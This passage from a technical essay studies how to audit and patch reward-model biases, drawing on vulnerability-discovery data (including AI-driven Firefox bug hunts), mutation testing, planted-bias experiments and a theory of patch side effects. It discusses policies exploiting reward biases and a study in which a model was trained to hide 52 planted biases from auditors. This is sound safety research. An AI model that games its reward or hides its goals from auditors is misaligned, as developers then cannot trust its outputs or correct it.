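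Reports of these old vulnerabilities declined slowly, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. Their median lifetime, counted from the start of the study, was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD was also closer to a fixed program than most, since 61% of the lines in the final version dated from before the study began.

The main limit is that Ozment and Schechter counted reports without a good measure of how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. Reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in the old code. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), examined vulnerability records for several products and found little evidence that the vulnerabilities were running out.

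Records of attacks come closer to measuring harm, because every entry is a flaw that somebody exploited. Project Zero tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a fix. Six of the 24 zero-days detected in use in 2020 were variants of flaws that vendors already knew about, as were 17 of the 41 detected in 2022. According to Stone's mid-year review for 2022, the vendor had blocked the original attack's path for some of these flaws but left the underlying cause in place, so attackers reached the same flaw by another path.

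These counts cover only attacks that someone detected, and researchers may be better at detecting attacks that resemble earlier ones. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for narrow patches. A penalty on the number of tokens blocks one way to get a high score. If the reward model rewards anything that looks thorough, responses can still score highly by adding headings or invented detail, and a regression suite that tests only for length would miss this.

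### The price of the next find

Fuzzing gives the cleanest data on how much effort it takes to find more bugs, because the search is automatic and easy to measure. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran two leading fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding a few more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. In their illustration, each additional bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines.

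This result can arise if faults are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of frequency. Suppose a reward model has ten biases that each appear in between 1% and 10% of responses, ten more that appear in between 0.1% and 1%, and so on. An auditor who reads ten times as many responses reaches the next band and finds about ten more biases, so the total found grows with the logarithm of the number of responses read. On a plot with linear axes, this curve seems to flatten even though there are always more biases to find.

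A defender and an attacker with similar tools find mostly the same easy bugs, and with more machines they find them sooner. So patching an easily found bias is worthwhile even if the list of biases is endless, because an optimizer would have found that bias quickly.

Böhme and Falk's law on the compute needed to find new bugs holds for a given fuzzer. It doesn't cover the introduction of a different kind of search, as happened with Firefox.

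### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla had fuzzed and reviewed its Firefox browser for many years, and by 2025 the rate of bug discovery looked stable. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) charts 20 to 30 security fixes in each month of that year. The monthly average was 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

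In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic searched Firefox's code with their language model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The wider effort scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 bug reports. Some of the less serious findings were the kind that fuzzers usually catch, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* notes that the model also found classes of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

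Mozilla then used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more flaws in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all releases in April, it fixed 423 security bugs, about 20 times the monthly average for 2025.

Mozilla's harness and the effort it put in had changed along with the model. Mozilla gives the harness, the software that lets a model write test cases, run them and discard any suspected bug it can't reproduce, as much credit as the model. Mozilla had already responded to the first batch of reports as if to a security incident, an engineer told Axios in *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), and more than 100 people contributed code to the later, larger effort. AI-written bug reports also improved outside Firefox. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026),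 from the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, describes those sent to open-source projects as mostly worthless in 2025 and mostly worth reading in 2026.

In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all. By May, Mozilla engineers were writing that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs, though they were pleased with the direction.

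On November 5, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, as reported in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). The model also helped show that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

| Model | Flaws found | Rated high severity |
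|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81 |

The last search found fewer than half as many high-severity flaws as the one before. This may not be the start of a decline, because the searches differed in effort and in the parts of the code they covered. Mozilla also kept finding and fixing bugs through its own search between April and November, and the 81 were in addition to those.

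Security fixes now take 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report citing unnamed foreign media (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic and thinks AI lets the team fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The same report says Google's Chrome had a record 429 fixes in June, so the surge is not limited to Firefox.

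A rising share of effort is compatible with convergence, because quickly clearing a large backlog of old flaws would take a lot of effort for a while. If the fixes are converging, that effort should later fall, but it had not by late November.

### Counting the fixes

A discovery curve for Firefox based on public advisories would include a change in how bugs are counted. An advisory lists entries with CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalog of vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that Firefox 150 had only 41 entries because three of them were bundles of internally found bugs. Mozilla gives the bundle sizes as 154, 55 and 107.

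Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 155, *Mozilla Foundation Security Advisory 2026-82*, still bundled bugs that Mozilla had found internally. Mozilla had stopped doing this by October, and every bug now has its own advisory, according to a note in its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Two weeks later, Firefox 159 came out with 167 entries, 108 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

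Firefox fixed bugs at a similar weekly rate in its April and October releases, about 88 and 84 per week, although the number of advisory entries rose from 41 to 167. Three of the April entries were bundles containing 316 bugs in total, so with the other 38 entries the April release fixed about 354 bugs, more than twice as many as the October release. The weekly rates are closer because Firefox had moved from a four-week release cycle to a two-week one, which OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) mentions in its notes on the October release.

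So the same two releases can show a steep rise, a steep fall or no change, depending on the comparison. The weekly comparison is the fairest of the three, but it is rough because it leaves out the smaller updates between main releases and uses only one release at each end. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), of Firefox's security team, write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because vendors don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves.

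Records of reward-model biases have the same weakness, but more severely. A browser bug at least corresponds to a fix in the code, whereas the number of biases on a list depends on how finely the person compiling it divides them.

A bug count also doesn't measure harm. Mozilla rates severity mostly by the type of memory error and assumes that any such flaw could be exploited with enough work. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write working attacks for the flaws it had found, the model succeeded in two cases after several hundred attempts. Both attacks worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which confines the damage from a compromised web page. Later models are much better at writing attacks, so these figures don't show that the remaining flaws are harmless.

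### What a flat curve can mean

Firefox's curve was flat in 2025 because the search was too weak to find the remaining flaws, not because few were left. At least three of the bugs that Mozilla disclosed in 2026 had been present throughout the flat period. One was 15 years old and another was 20. The third depended on a special setting in HTML tables and had escaped the fuzzers for years, even though it needed only a tiny test case.

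Older methods were also still finding bugs. Of the 423 bugs fixed in April, 41 came from outside reports and roughly 37 from fuzzing and other techniques that didn't use the new pipeline. Together, these are more than three times the monthly total for 2025. Some of the outside reporters were probably using AI too, so traditional methods probably don't account for all of these bugs.

A better search can change the kind of flaws found as well as the number. In *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, Kovacs (2026) reports Google's finding that recent vulnerabilities discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This suggests that the flaws a weak search misses can be serious.

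For reward models, then, a flat curve is informative only about the search that produced it, as the triple-space bias already suggested.

There is a way to do better with two searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one auditor finds $n_1$ biases, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is about

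$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two auditors each find 20 biases, the estimated total is 40 when 10 of them overlap and 200 when only two do.

The usual practice of fixing flaws between searches removes the evidence needed for this estimate. Mozilla fixed the flaws from each search before the next one ran, so the model used in the next search could not find them again. A reward-model developer can avoid this with little extra work by keeping the unpatched model and running every new audit method on both it and the current version.

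Even then, the estimate is likely to be too low, because it assumes that all biases are equally easy to find. Flaws that are already known tend to be the easier ones to find, so a high success rate on them doesn't show that few others remain. Before looking for new flaws in Firefox, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could find known vulnerabilities in old versions. It found a high percentage of them, though Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been in its training data. Opus 4.6 then found 22 flaws in the current version, and Mythos Preview later found 271 more.

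### Does the argument for finiteness carry over?

Mozilla expects the search for flaws to end, partly because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part is correct. This makes it "complex, but not arbitrarily complex". Mozilla's engineers had also seen only flaws that an elite human researcher could have found. If human understanding limits how obscure a flaw can be, and machines now match the best humans, then machines should be able to find every flaw.

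This is a reasonable but unproven argument about Firefox. Nobody has seen a flaw beyond human ability, but that could also be because current models can't find such flaws or people can't recognize them. No number of new discoveries could refute the claim that defects are finite. A series of stronger and stronger searches that found less and less in the same code would support it, but the record so far contains no such series.

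The argument fits a neural reward model badly. Training produces the model's weights all at once, without designed modules or a description of what each part should do. Researchers can find directions in the activations that correspond to length or confidence, but they can't read through the weights and confirm that a particular region is free of bias. Mozilla qualifies its own claim by warning that if AI-written code outgrows human comprehension, the complexity of bugs may grow as fast as the ability to find them. That warning applies to a reward model from the start, because its weights are already beyond human comprehension.

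A reward model can make only finitely many errors on responses of a given length, because there are only finitely many such responses. This helps an auditor only if the number of separate patches is manageable and one patch doesn't undo another.

Suspected faults are also harder to check in a reward model than in a browser. Mozilla's harness filters out false alarms at scale by running test cases and checking whether the browser corrupts its memory. A suspected bias has to be assessed by a judge, who may share it. An automated search for biases would therefore produce more false alarms than Mozilla's does and would also dismiss some real biases as false alarms.

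Unlike Mozilla, which can't control who attacks Firefox or how hard, the developer of a reward model usually runs the optimizer and can raise $\beta$, stop training early or read the policy's responses before anyone else does. The developer can therefore tolerate leftover faults that would be unacceptable in a browser, as long as the reward model isn't given to someone who will optimize against it harder.

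Mozilla prevented some sandbox escapes without first finding every flaw. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Instead of fixing the reports one by one, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default. Its engineers later found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of the AI searches, and the change had blocked them all.

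## Planted faults: mutation testing and its use on reward models

Developers can check whether a flat discovery curve reflects a weak search by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. Software engineers have done this for decades, calling it mutation testing, and have checked the method against hundreds of real faults. Researchers now plant biases in reward models too, but mostly common ones that are easy to describe, while the biases that do the most damage under optimization may be rare and hard to describe.

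### How mutation testing works

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small, deliberate change, such as a reversed comparison. Testers generate many mutants automatically and run the same test suite on each. If a test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it. A university course's *Lecture 2* uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
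    return b;
}
```

Here are three mutants and the result of running two tests on each:

| Mutant | Test: `min(2, 1)` should be 1 | Test: `min(1, 2)` should be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | Killed (returns 2) | Killed (returns 2) |
| The `if` line is gone | Survives (returns 1) | Killed (returns 2) |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | Survives (returns 1) | Survives (returns 1) |

No test can kill the third mutant. It behaves differently only when the two numbers are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one the function returns. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the count:

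$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

A suite with only the first test scores 50%. The tester can see from the surviving mutant that the suite needs a case in which the first number is smaller. Adding the second test raises the score to 100%.

No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant in real programs, so researchers often assume that any mutant the developers' full test suite fails to kill is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) did this for five Java programs in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, and excluded 35% of the mutants in one of them. The full suite then scores 100% by definition, so the score is useful only for comparing smaller suites drawn from it.

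A mutation score measures the quality of the tests, not directly that of the program. In the example, the original function passed every test. If its users had wanted the larger number, the function and the tests would both have been wrong, but the score would still have been 100%.

Two assumptions connect planted faults to real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) traces both to 1978 work by DeMillo and colleagues. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so real mistakes look like small changes to a correct program. The coupling effect is the claim that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

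### How well mutants stand in for real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the coupling effect using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added one test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the added test also killed a mutant that the original suite had missed.

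Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants. Another 32 would need stronger or new kinds of mutants. In one of these, the code looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last, a mistake that standard tools don't imitate because they don't swap one library call for a similar one. For the remaining 63 faults, Just and colleagues could think of no obvious kind of mutant that would help.

Some of the coupling comes from running more code. An added test that reached new lines killed 28 new mutants on average, compared with two for a test that didn't. In 40% of the cases without new lines, the added test killed no new mutants.

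The sample is also biased in favor of mutants. It includes only faults that developers had found, fixed and written a test for, and Just and colleagues had to discard more than two thirds of their 1,179 candidate fixes. It therefore leaves out faults that nobody has found, which are the ones a tester wants the mutation score to predict.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) pointed to the further problem that a larger test suite kills more mutants and finds more real faults simply because it has more tests. They drew thousands of random suites for 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. The correlation between mutation score and finding the real fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 across suites of all sizes, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size.

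A mutation score is a poor predictor of whether a given suite will find a given fault. But where the difference was statistically significant, suites in the top 10% by mutation score still beat random suites of the same size, by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. The improvement was not significant for 40% of the Java faults. Papadakis and colleagues also found that for half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault. Fewer than 1% of all the mutants did, so most of a suite's score comes from mutants that don't help predict whether the suite will find the fault.

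Coverage, the share of the code that a test suite runs, takes less computation to measure but is no better a guide to the suite's effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 suites of fixed sizes and compared their coverage with the share of mutants they killed. For Joda Time, a date-and-time library, the correlation was at least 0.80 when they ignored suite size and close to zero when they held it constant. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, holding size constant lowered the correlation from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter definitions of coverage made little difference. Because the study judged effectiveness by mutants, its result also depends on the coupling effect.

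A reward-model developer might report an audit's coverage as the share of prompt topics it includes. The software results give reason to be cautious about this measure, since it is easier for a test to run a faulty line of code than to detect the fault. Similarly, an audit can include political questions without comparing normally spaced responses with triple-spaced ones.

### Mutants of neural networks

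The competent programmer hypothesis has no obvious equivalent for a reward model, because nobody writes its weights. But the coupling effect can be tested, and Ahmed and colleagues did so on 86 real faults in deep-learning programs, using two kinds of mutants. They made pre-training mutants by changing the data or the training code and then training a new network, and post-training mutants by editing the weights or layers of a trained network.

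The measure of coupling was the probability that an input that exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault. Most ways of making pre-training mutants had a median above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. The best post-training method reached about 0.5. A stricter measure was the number of inputs that exposed both the mutant and the fault, as a share of those that exposed either. Even for pre-training mutants, the medians were only 0.15 to 0.25.

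Coupling was weaker for the 19 faults that came from bad data, and many reward-model biases come from preference data. None of the programs was a reward model, so the numbers may not carry over, but they are a reason to plant a bias through the data rather than add it to a finished model. However, every pre-training mutant needs a new training run, and Ahmed and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training mutants take about 1/150 of the time.

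### Testing reward models with altered responses

Before planting biases, a developer needs tests that could detect them. The counterfactual pairs introduced earlier can serve this purpose.

Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs for each format feature by removing the feature from responses that had it, and ran the pairs on several preference models. One model, ArmoRM, chose the version with a list in 50.5% of pairs, which is nearly neutral, but chose the version with bold text in 98%, so a suite that tested only lists would have missed its bias toward bold text.

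These tests depend on the edit being harmless. Removing bold text from long instructions could make them slightly harder to use, in which case a small preference for bold would be correct. The tests also cover only the edits somebody thought of. Mutation testing can expose gaps in that coverage, because a planted bias that no test detects points to a missing edit.

### Planting a bias through the data

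Zhang and colleagues planted the list bias described earlier, and a similar bias toward bold text, at several doses. They first deleted every training pair that contained the feature, so they controlled almost all the evidence for it. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the resulting reward model preferred the version with the feature.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
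|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The same 0.14% dose raised the preference for lists by 20 points but the preference for bold by only 3.5. With 200 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 3.5 points, so the model may not have learned the bold bias at all. In that case, an auditor who failed to find the bias would be correct. A planted bias that has no effect is the reward-model version of an equivalent mutant, so developers should confirm that each planted bias works before they count it.

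The first row also shows that the model still preferred bold text after Zhang and colleagues had deleted all the pairs containing it, so it had picked up the preference somewhere else. Policies trained with the planted reward models used more bold text and lists than before, but so did a policy trained with the unplanted model. Without that comparison, the planted bias could have seemed to explain the whole change.

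### Planting a bias in the score

To check whether their automated search had missed any significant biases, Wang and colleagues planted three preferences by changing the reward model's output: for openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly", for section headers and for lists. Whenever a response had the feature, they added a fixed bonus to the score from the copy used as the reward model and subtracted the same amount from the score of the copy used as the judge. They also added random noise to both scores to represent other influences.

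The search proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the feature was in the sampled responses mattered more. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any "obvious and pervasive biases".

That conclusion is suitably modest, because they tested only the first step, in which a language model proposes candidates, and ran each condition just ten times. Even ten successes out of ten would leave a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 100%. All three features are also very common in chatbot responses. The triple-space bias would have been a much harder test, since none of the ordinary responses had it. A bonus added to the final score is also closer to a post-training mutant than to a bias learned from data. A learned bias might depend on the topic or mix with other features.

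### Blind audits with many planted biases

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs, and teams of auditors tried to discover what it was hiding. Some teams failed, even after tens of hours of work.

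Kocher and colleagues later tried an automated method on an open replication. They ran ordinary text through the model and a version from before the biases were planted, then listed the words whose predicted scores had risen most often. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and several chemical elements.

Anthropic's list included some biases held out for testing. One was a supposed preference for color words in Spanish answers. Kocher and colleagues found traces of it when they used Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text mattered. This is encouraging, but a single case can't show how well an audit detects held-out biases in general.

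Finding a related word is also far short of finding the bias. "Swift" appeared on the list because of a bias about one symbol in the Swift programming language, and an auditor who saw only the word would still have a lot of work to do. The method also has two further advantages here that it wouldn't have with natural biases. The first is that it needs a copy of the model from just before the bias appeared, which is available when the bias is planted. The second is that all 52 biases shared a theme, so finding one makes the others easier to find. The method picked up this theme too, with "AI" as the top word.

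How researchers plant a bias also affects whether auditors find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 language models with planted quirks using the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words. The tool worked better on models whose general knowledge had survived the planting, with a correlation of 0.76, so planting that damages this knowledge can make a quirk harder to find. Other planting methods can make a quirk too easy to find. Kocher and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who argue that narrow training leaves unrealistically clear traces. An auditor's success rate on planted biases could therefore underestimate or overestimate the rate for natural ones.

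### Estimating how many biases are left

Suppose a developer plants 20 biases in a copy of a reward model, confirms that they work, and gives the copy to an auditor. The auditor finds 18 of them, along with 9 biases that nobody planted.

This is the fish-counting method from the discussion of Firefox, with the planted biases as the marked fish. The auditor found 18 of 20, or 90%. If natural biases are equally easy to find, the 9 are 90% of the total:

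$$\hat N_{\text{natural}} = 9 \times \frac{20}{18} = 10$$

Only one natural bias should be left, and chance alone doesn't change this estimate much. With 20 planted biases, the 95% confidence interval for the auditor's success rate is about 70% to 97%, which implies a total of roughly 9 to 13 natural biases.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters far more. The table shows what the same 9 discoveries would imply if natural biases were found at other rates.

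| Chance of finding a natural bias | Natural biases in total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 10% | 90 | 81 |

The audit can't distinguish these rows, because the 18 recovered biases show only how well the auditor finds planted biases. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand in programs seemed harder to detect than real ones. If the same is true of planted biases, the estimate of 10 is too high by at most one, since the auditor has already found 9. If planted biases are easier to find than real ones, the estimate is too low, and there is no limit to the size of the error.

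Natural biases probably also vary in how hard they are to find. If there were 8 common biases that the auditor finds 90% of the time and 90 rare ones that it finds 2% of the time, it would find $7.2 + 1.8 = 9$ on average, as before, but 89 would remain.

False alarms distort the estimate too. If two of the 9 natural biases were false alarms, the estimate would fall to about 8. In the language-model audits of *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy in roughly 25% of sessions, though nobody had planted one. The model might really have leaned toward nuclear energy. The count of planted biases can't show whether it did, so someone has to check each natural find separately.

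### What an adequacy score could certify

For a reward model, the mutation score would be the share of planted biases that a suite or an audit detects, counting only biases that take effect. If an audit detects 20 out of 20, we can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 86% of such biases, but only for those planted by the same method, at the same strengths and frequencies, and on the same set of prompts. Raising that bound to 95% would require detecting 59 out of 59, which means 59 training runs if each bias needs its own. Planting several biases in one model would take fewer runs, but the biases may interfere with one another.

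The choice of planted biases matters more than their number. As the triple-spacing example showed, optimization can make a very rare bias dominant. Planting biases that rare would test an audit fairly, and most sampling-based audits would fail. A developer should therefore report separate scores for common and rare biases, since a single average could be high only because most of the planted biases were common.

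Developers can also check whether their planted biases resemble natural ones. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose probabilistic coupling, a method for judging how well a set of software test goals represents a given fault. The reward-model version would use biases discovered only after release. If tests that catch the planted biases would also have caught those, the planted ones are reasonable substitutes. Like the Java study, this comparison still leaves out faults that nobody has found.

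The score is more useful for improving an audit than for deciding when to stop. Each missed bias points to a specific gap, such as a topic without prompts or an edit that no test makes, and Papadakis and colleagues' results suggest that closing such gaps can help find real faults. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the reward model is robust, because a suite can catch every planted bias while the model has many others. It also doesn't guarantee that a patch works, since Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed audit distribution can't reliably distinguish a patch that helps the trained policy from one that harms it. To test for that, a developer would have to train a policy on the reward model with the planted biases and see whether the audit catches the ones the policy learns to exploit.

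## Theory of reward edits: what removing one bias does to the others

A patch can remove only the bias it targets, leave the rest of the reward model unchanged, and still lower the quality of the trained policy's responses. This can happen because features of responses are correlated, so when a policy stops optimizing for one feature, its responses usually change in others too. Lamparth and colleagues developed a theory of these side effects, and in the simplest case the effect of a patch can be derived in one line of algebra.

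### A patch as a subtraction

Take a list of $K$ measurable features of a response, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and collect them in a vector $\Phi$. The linear reliance of a reward $r$ on these features is the vector of weights that best predicts the score on the audit distribution:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r]$$

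This is ordinary least-squares regression without a constant term. The weight on length is the change in score that goes with one more unit of length when the other listed features stay the same. The standard patch subtracts the fitted contribution of one feature:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If we rerun the regression on $r'$, the weight on feature $i$ is exactly zero and the other weights are the same as before. An audit for the named bias is therefore guaranteed to find none, so passing it is no evidence that the patch will help the policy. A fixed penalty per token has the same form, except that the developer chooses the weight instead of estimating it.

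### What can happen to the policy

To classify a patch, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the patched one. They record the change in average true quality and in the average of every other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if average quality doesn't depend on it once we fix the prompt and the other listed features.

| Change in true quality | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature shifts |
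|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In one of their experiments, a length penalty shortened answers but made the policy overconfident and less accurate, which puts it in the bottom right cell.

Overcorrection has two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, which is easy to fix by applying the same patch at lower strength. Or the feature may have carried real information about quality, which is harder to fix because even a weak patch may do harm. Testing the patch at several reduced strengths can distinguish the two.

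A patch is judged against the unpatched policy, so it can count as a success even if the resulting policy is still worse than the reference policy, the model before any reinforcement learning. A series of successful patches therefore doesn't by itself satisfy the bound on harm that a developer needs.

### Why audit scores can't identify the outcome

Let $\phi_1$ be length, $\phi_2$ confidence and $\phi_3$ accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model scores $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$, and the patch removes $\phi_1$. Suppose that under the reference policy the features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, unit variances and correlation matrix $\Sigma$. For a reward with weights $c$, the optimal policy multiplies this density by $\exp(c^\top\Phi/\beta)$. Completing the square shows that the result is a Gaussian with the same spread and a new mean:

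$$\text{mean of } \Phi \text{ after optimization} = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

The patch changes the weights from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$. It therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho_{12}/\beta$ and average accuracy by $-\rho_{13}/\beta$, where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation of length with confidence and $\rho_{13}$ its correlation with accuracy. Here are four reference policies, with $\beta = 1$:

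| $\rho_{12}$ | $\rho_{13}$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Suppose the developer audits the reward model on a fixed benchmark whose responses come from another source. The benchmark responses, their true quality, and their scores before and after the patch are the same in all four rows. Any statistic computed from them, such as ranking accuracy or win rate, is therefore also the same, even if an oracle supplies the true quality of every response. This proves the insufficiency theorem, which states that no score on the audit distribution can distinguish these outcomes in general.

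(In Lamparth and colleagues' version, the correlation in the two middle rows is +0.5, so confidence falls after the patch. Their definition counts a shift in either direction as substitution, which stretches the word. Flipping the sign gives a real transfer of pressure from length to confidence, and the proof still works.)

Audit scores can still be useful despite the theorem. It shows that four situations with the same scores can exist, not that they are equally common, and it applies only when the audit distribution differs from the reference policy. If the audit responses come from the reference policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate both changes by the reweighting described earlier, though the estimates can still miss the effect of rare responses. There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues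 in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

Rankings also don't reflect changes of scale. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. A patch can accidentally cause such a change. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, removing a bias raises the average squared score from 1.25 to 2, because the bias had been partly canceling other terms. Training then optimizes the reward more strongly, even though the developer didn't change $\beta$.

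### What measuring the policy adds

By the matching sufficiency theorem, a developer who measures true quality and all the listed features on responses from both trained policies can always identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful mainly as a guide to what developers should report. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against at least two reference policies, by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and recording correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published repair methods, and none had enough reported results to confirm a success.

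The hardest measurement is true quality, which needs a judge who doesn't share the reward model's biases. The theory also makes several assumptions about features:

- No listed feature is an exact combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This fails for counts, because a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.
- Every feature is either spurious or relevant. Length is usually a bit of both, and the theory then counts it as relevant, so a policy that shifts toward excess length would escape the label of substitution.
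- Averages capture the change. If half of a policy's answers become curt and the other half bloated, average length may not move at all.

With finite samples, a developer also has to decide how large a shift must be to count. Tracking more features makes it more likely that at least one will appear to shift by chance.

These measurements cover only the listed features, which is their most serious limit for convergence. Lamparth and colleagues say that passing shows "no substitution within the measured panel", which is weaker than no substitution. By measuring the policy, a developer can learn whether a patch moved pressure onto a known bias. An unknown bias can still absorb that pressure, though a fall in true quality would at least show that something had gone wrong.

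### Two biases, two patches

The same formula can follow the loop through a whole sequence of patches. Take two biased features with reward weights $g = (1, 1)$, unit variances, correlation $\rho$ and $\beta = 1$. The drift is the change in the average features between the reference policy and the optimized one:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\Sigma g}{\beta} = (1 + \rho,\; 1 + \rho)$$

To get a single measure of harm, suppose that quality is highest at the reference average and falls with the square of the distance from it, so that answers can be too long or too short. The quality lost is then exactly the squared length of the drift. (This makes both features matter for quality, so neither is spurious in the strict sense.)

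| | Drift, $\rho = -0.5$ | Harm | Drift, $\rho = +0.5$ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 |
| First weight removed | (−0.5, 1.0) | 1.25 | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.25 |
| Both weights removed | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When the correlation is positive, the two biases reinforce each other, and the first patch removes most of the harm. When it is negative, the first patch makes the harm two and a half times worse, because each bias had been limiting the other. For example, if long answers tend to hedge, a policy can't easily become both longer and more confident. Once length is no longer rewarded, the policy can become confident and overly short.

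The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The distance between the optimized and reference policies is $g^\top\Sigma g/(2\beta^2)$, which at $\rho = -0.5$ is 0.5 both before and after the first patch. The policy moves equally far by this measure, but in a more damaging direction.

More generally, for weights $a$ and $b$, removing $a$ changes the harm by

$$-(1+\rho^2)\,a^2 - 4\rho\, ab$$

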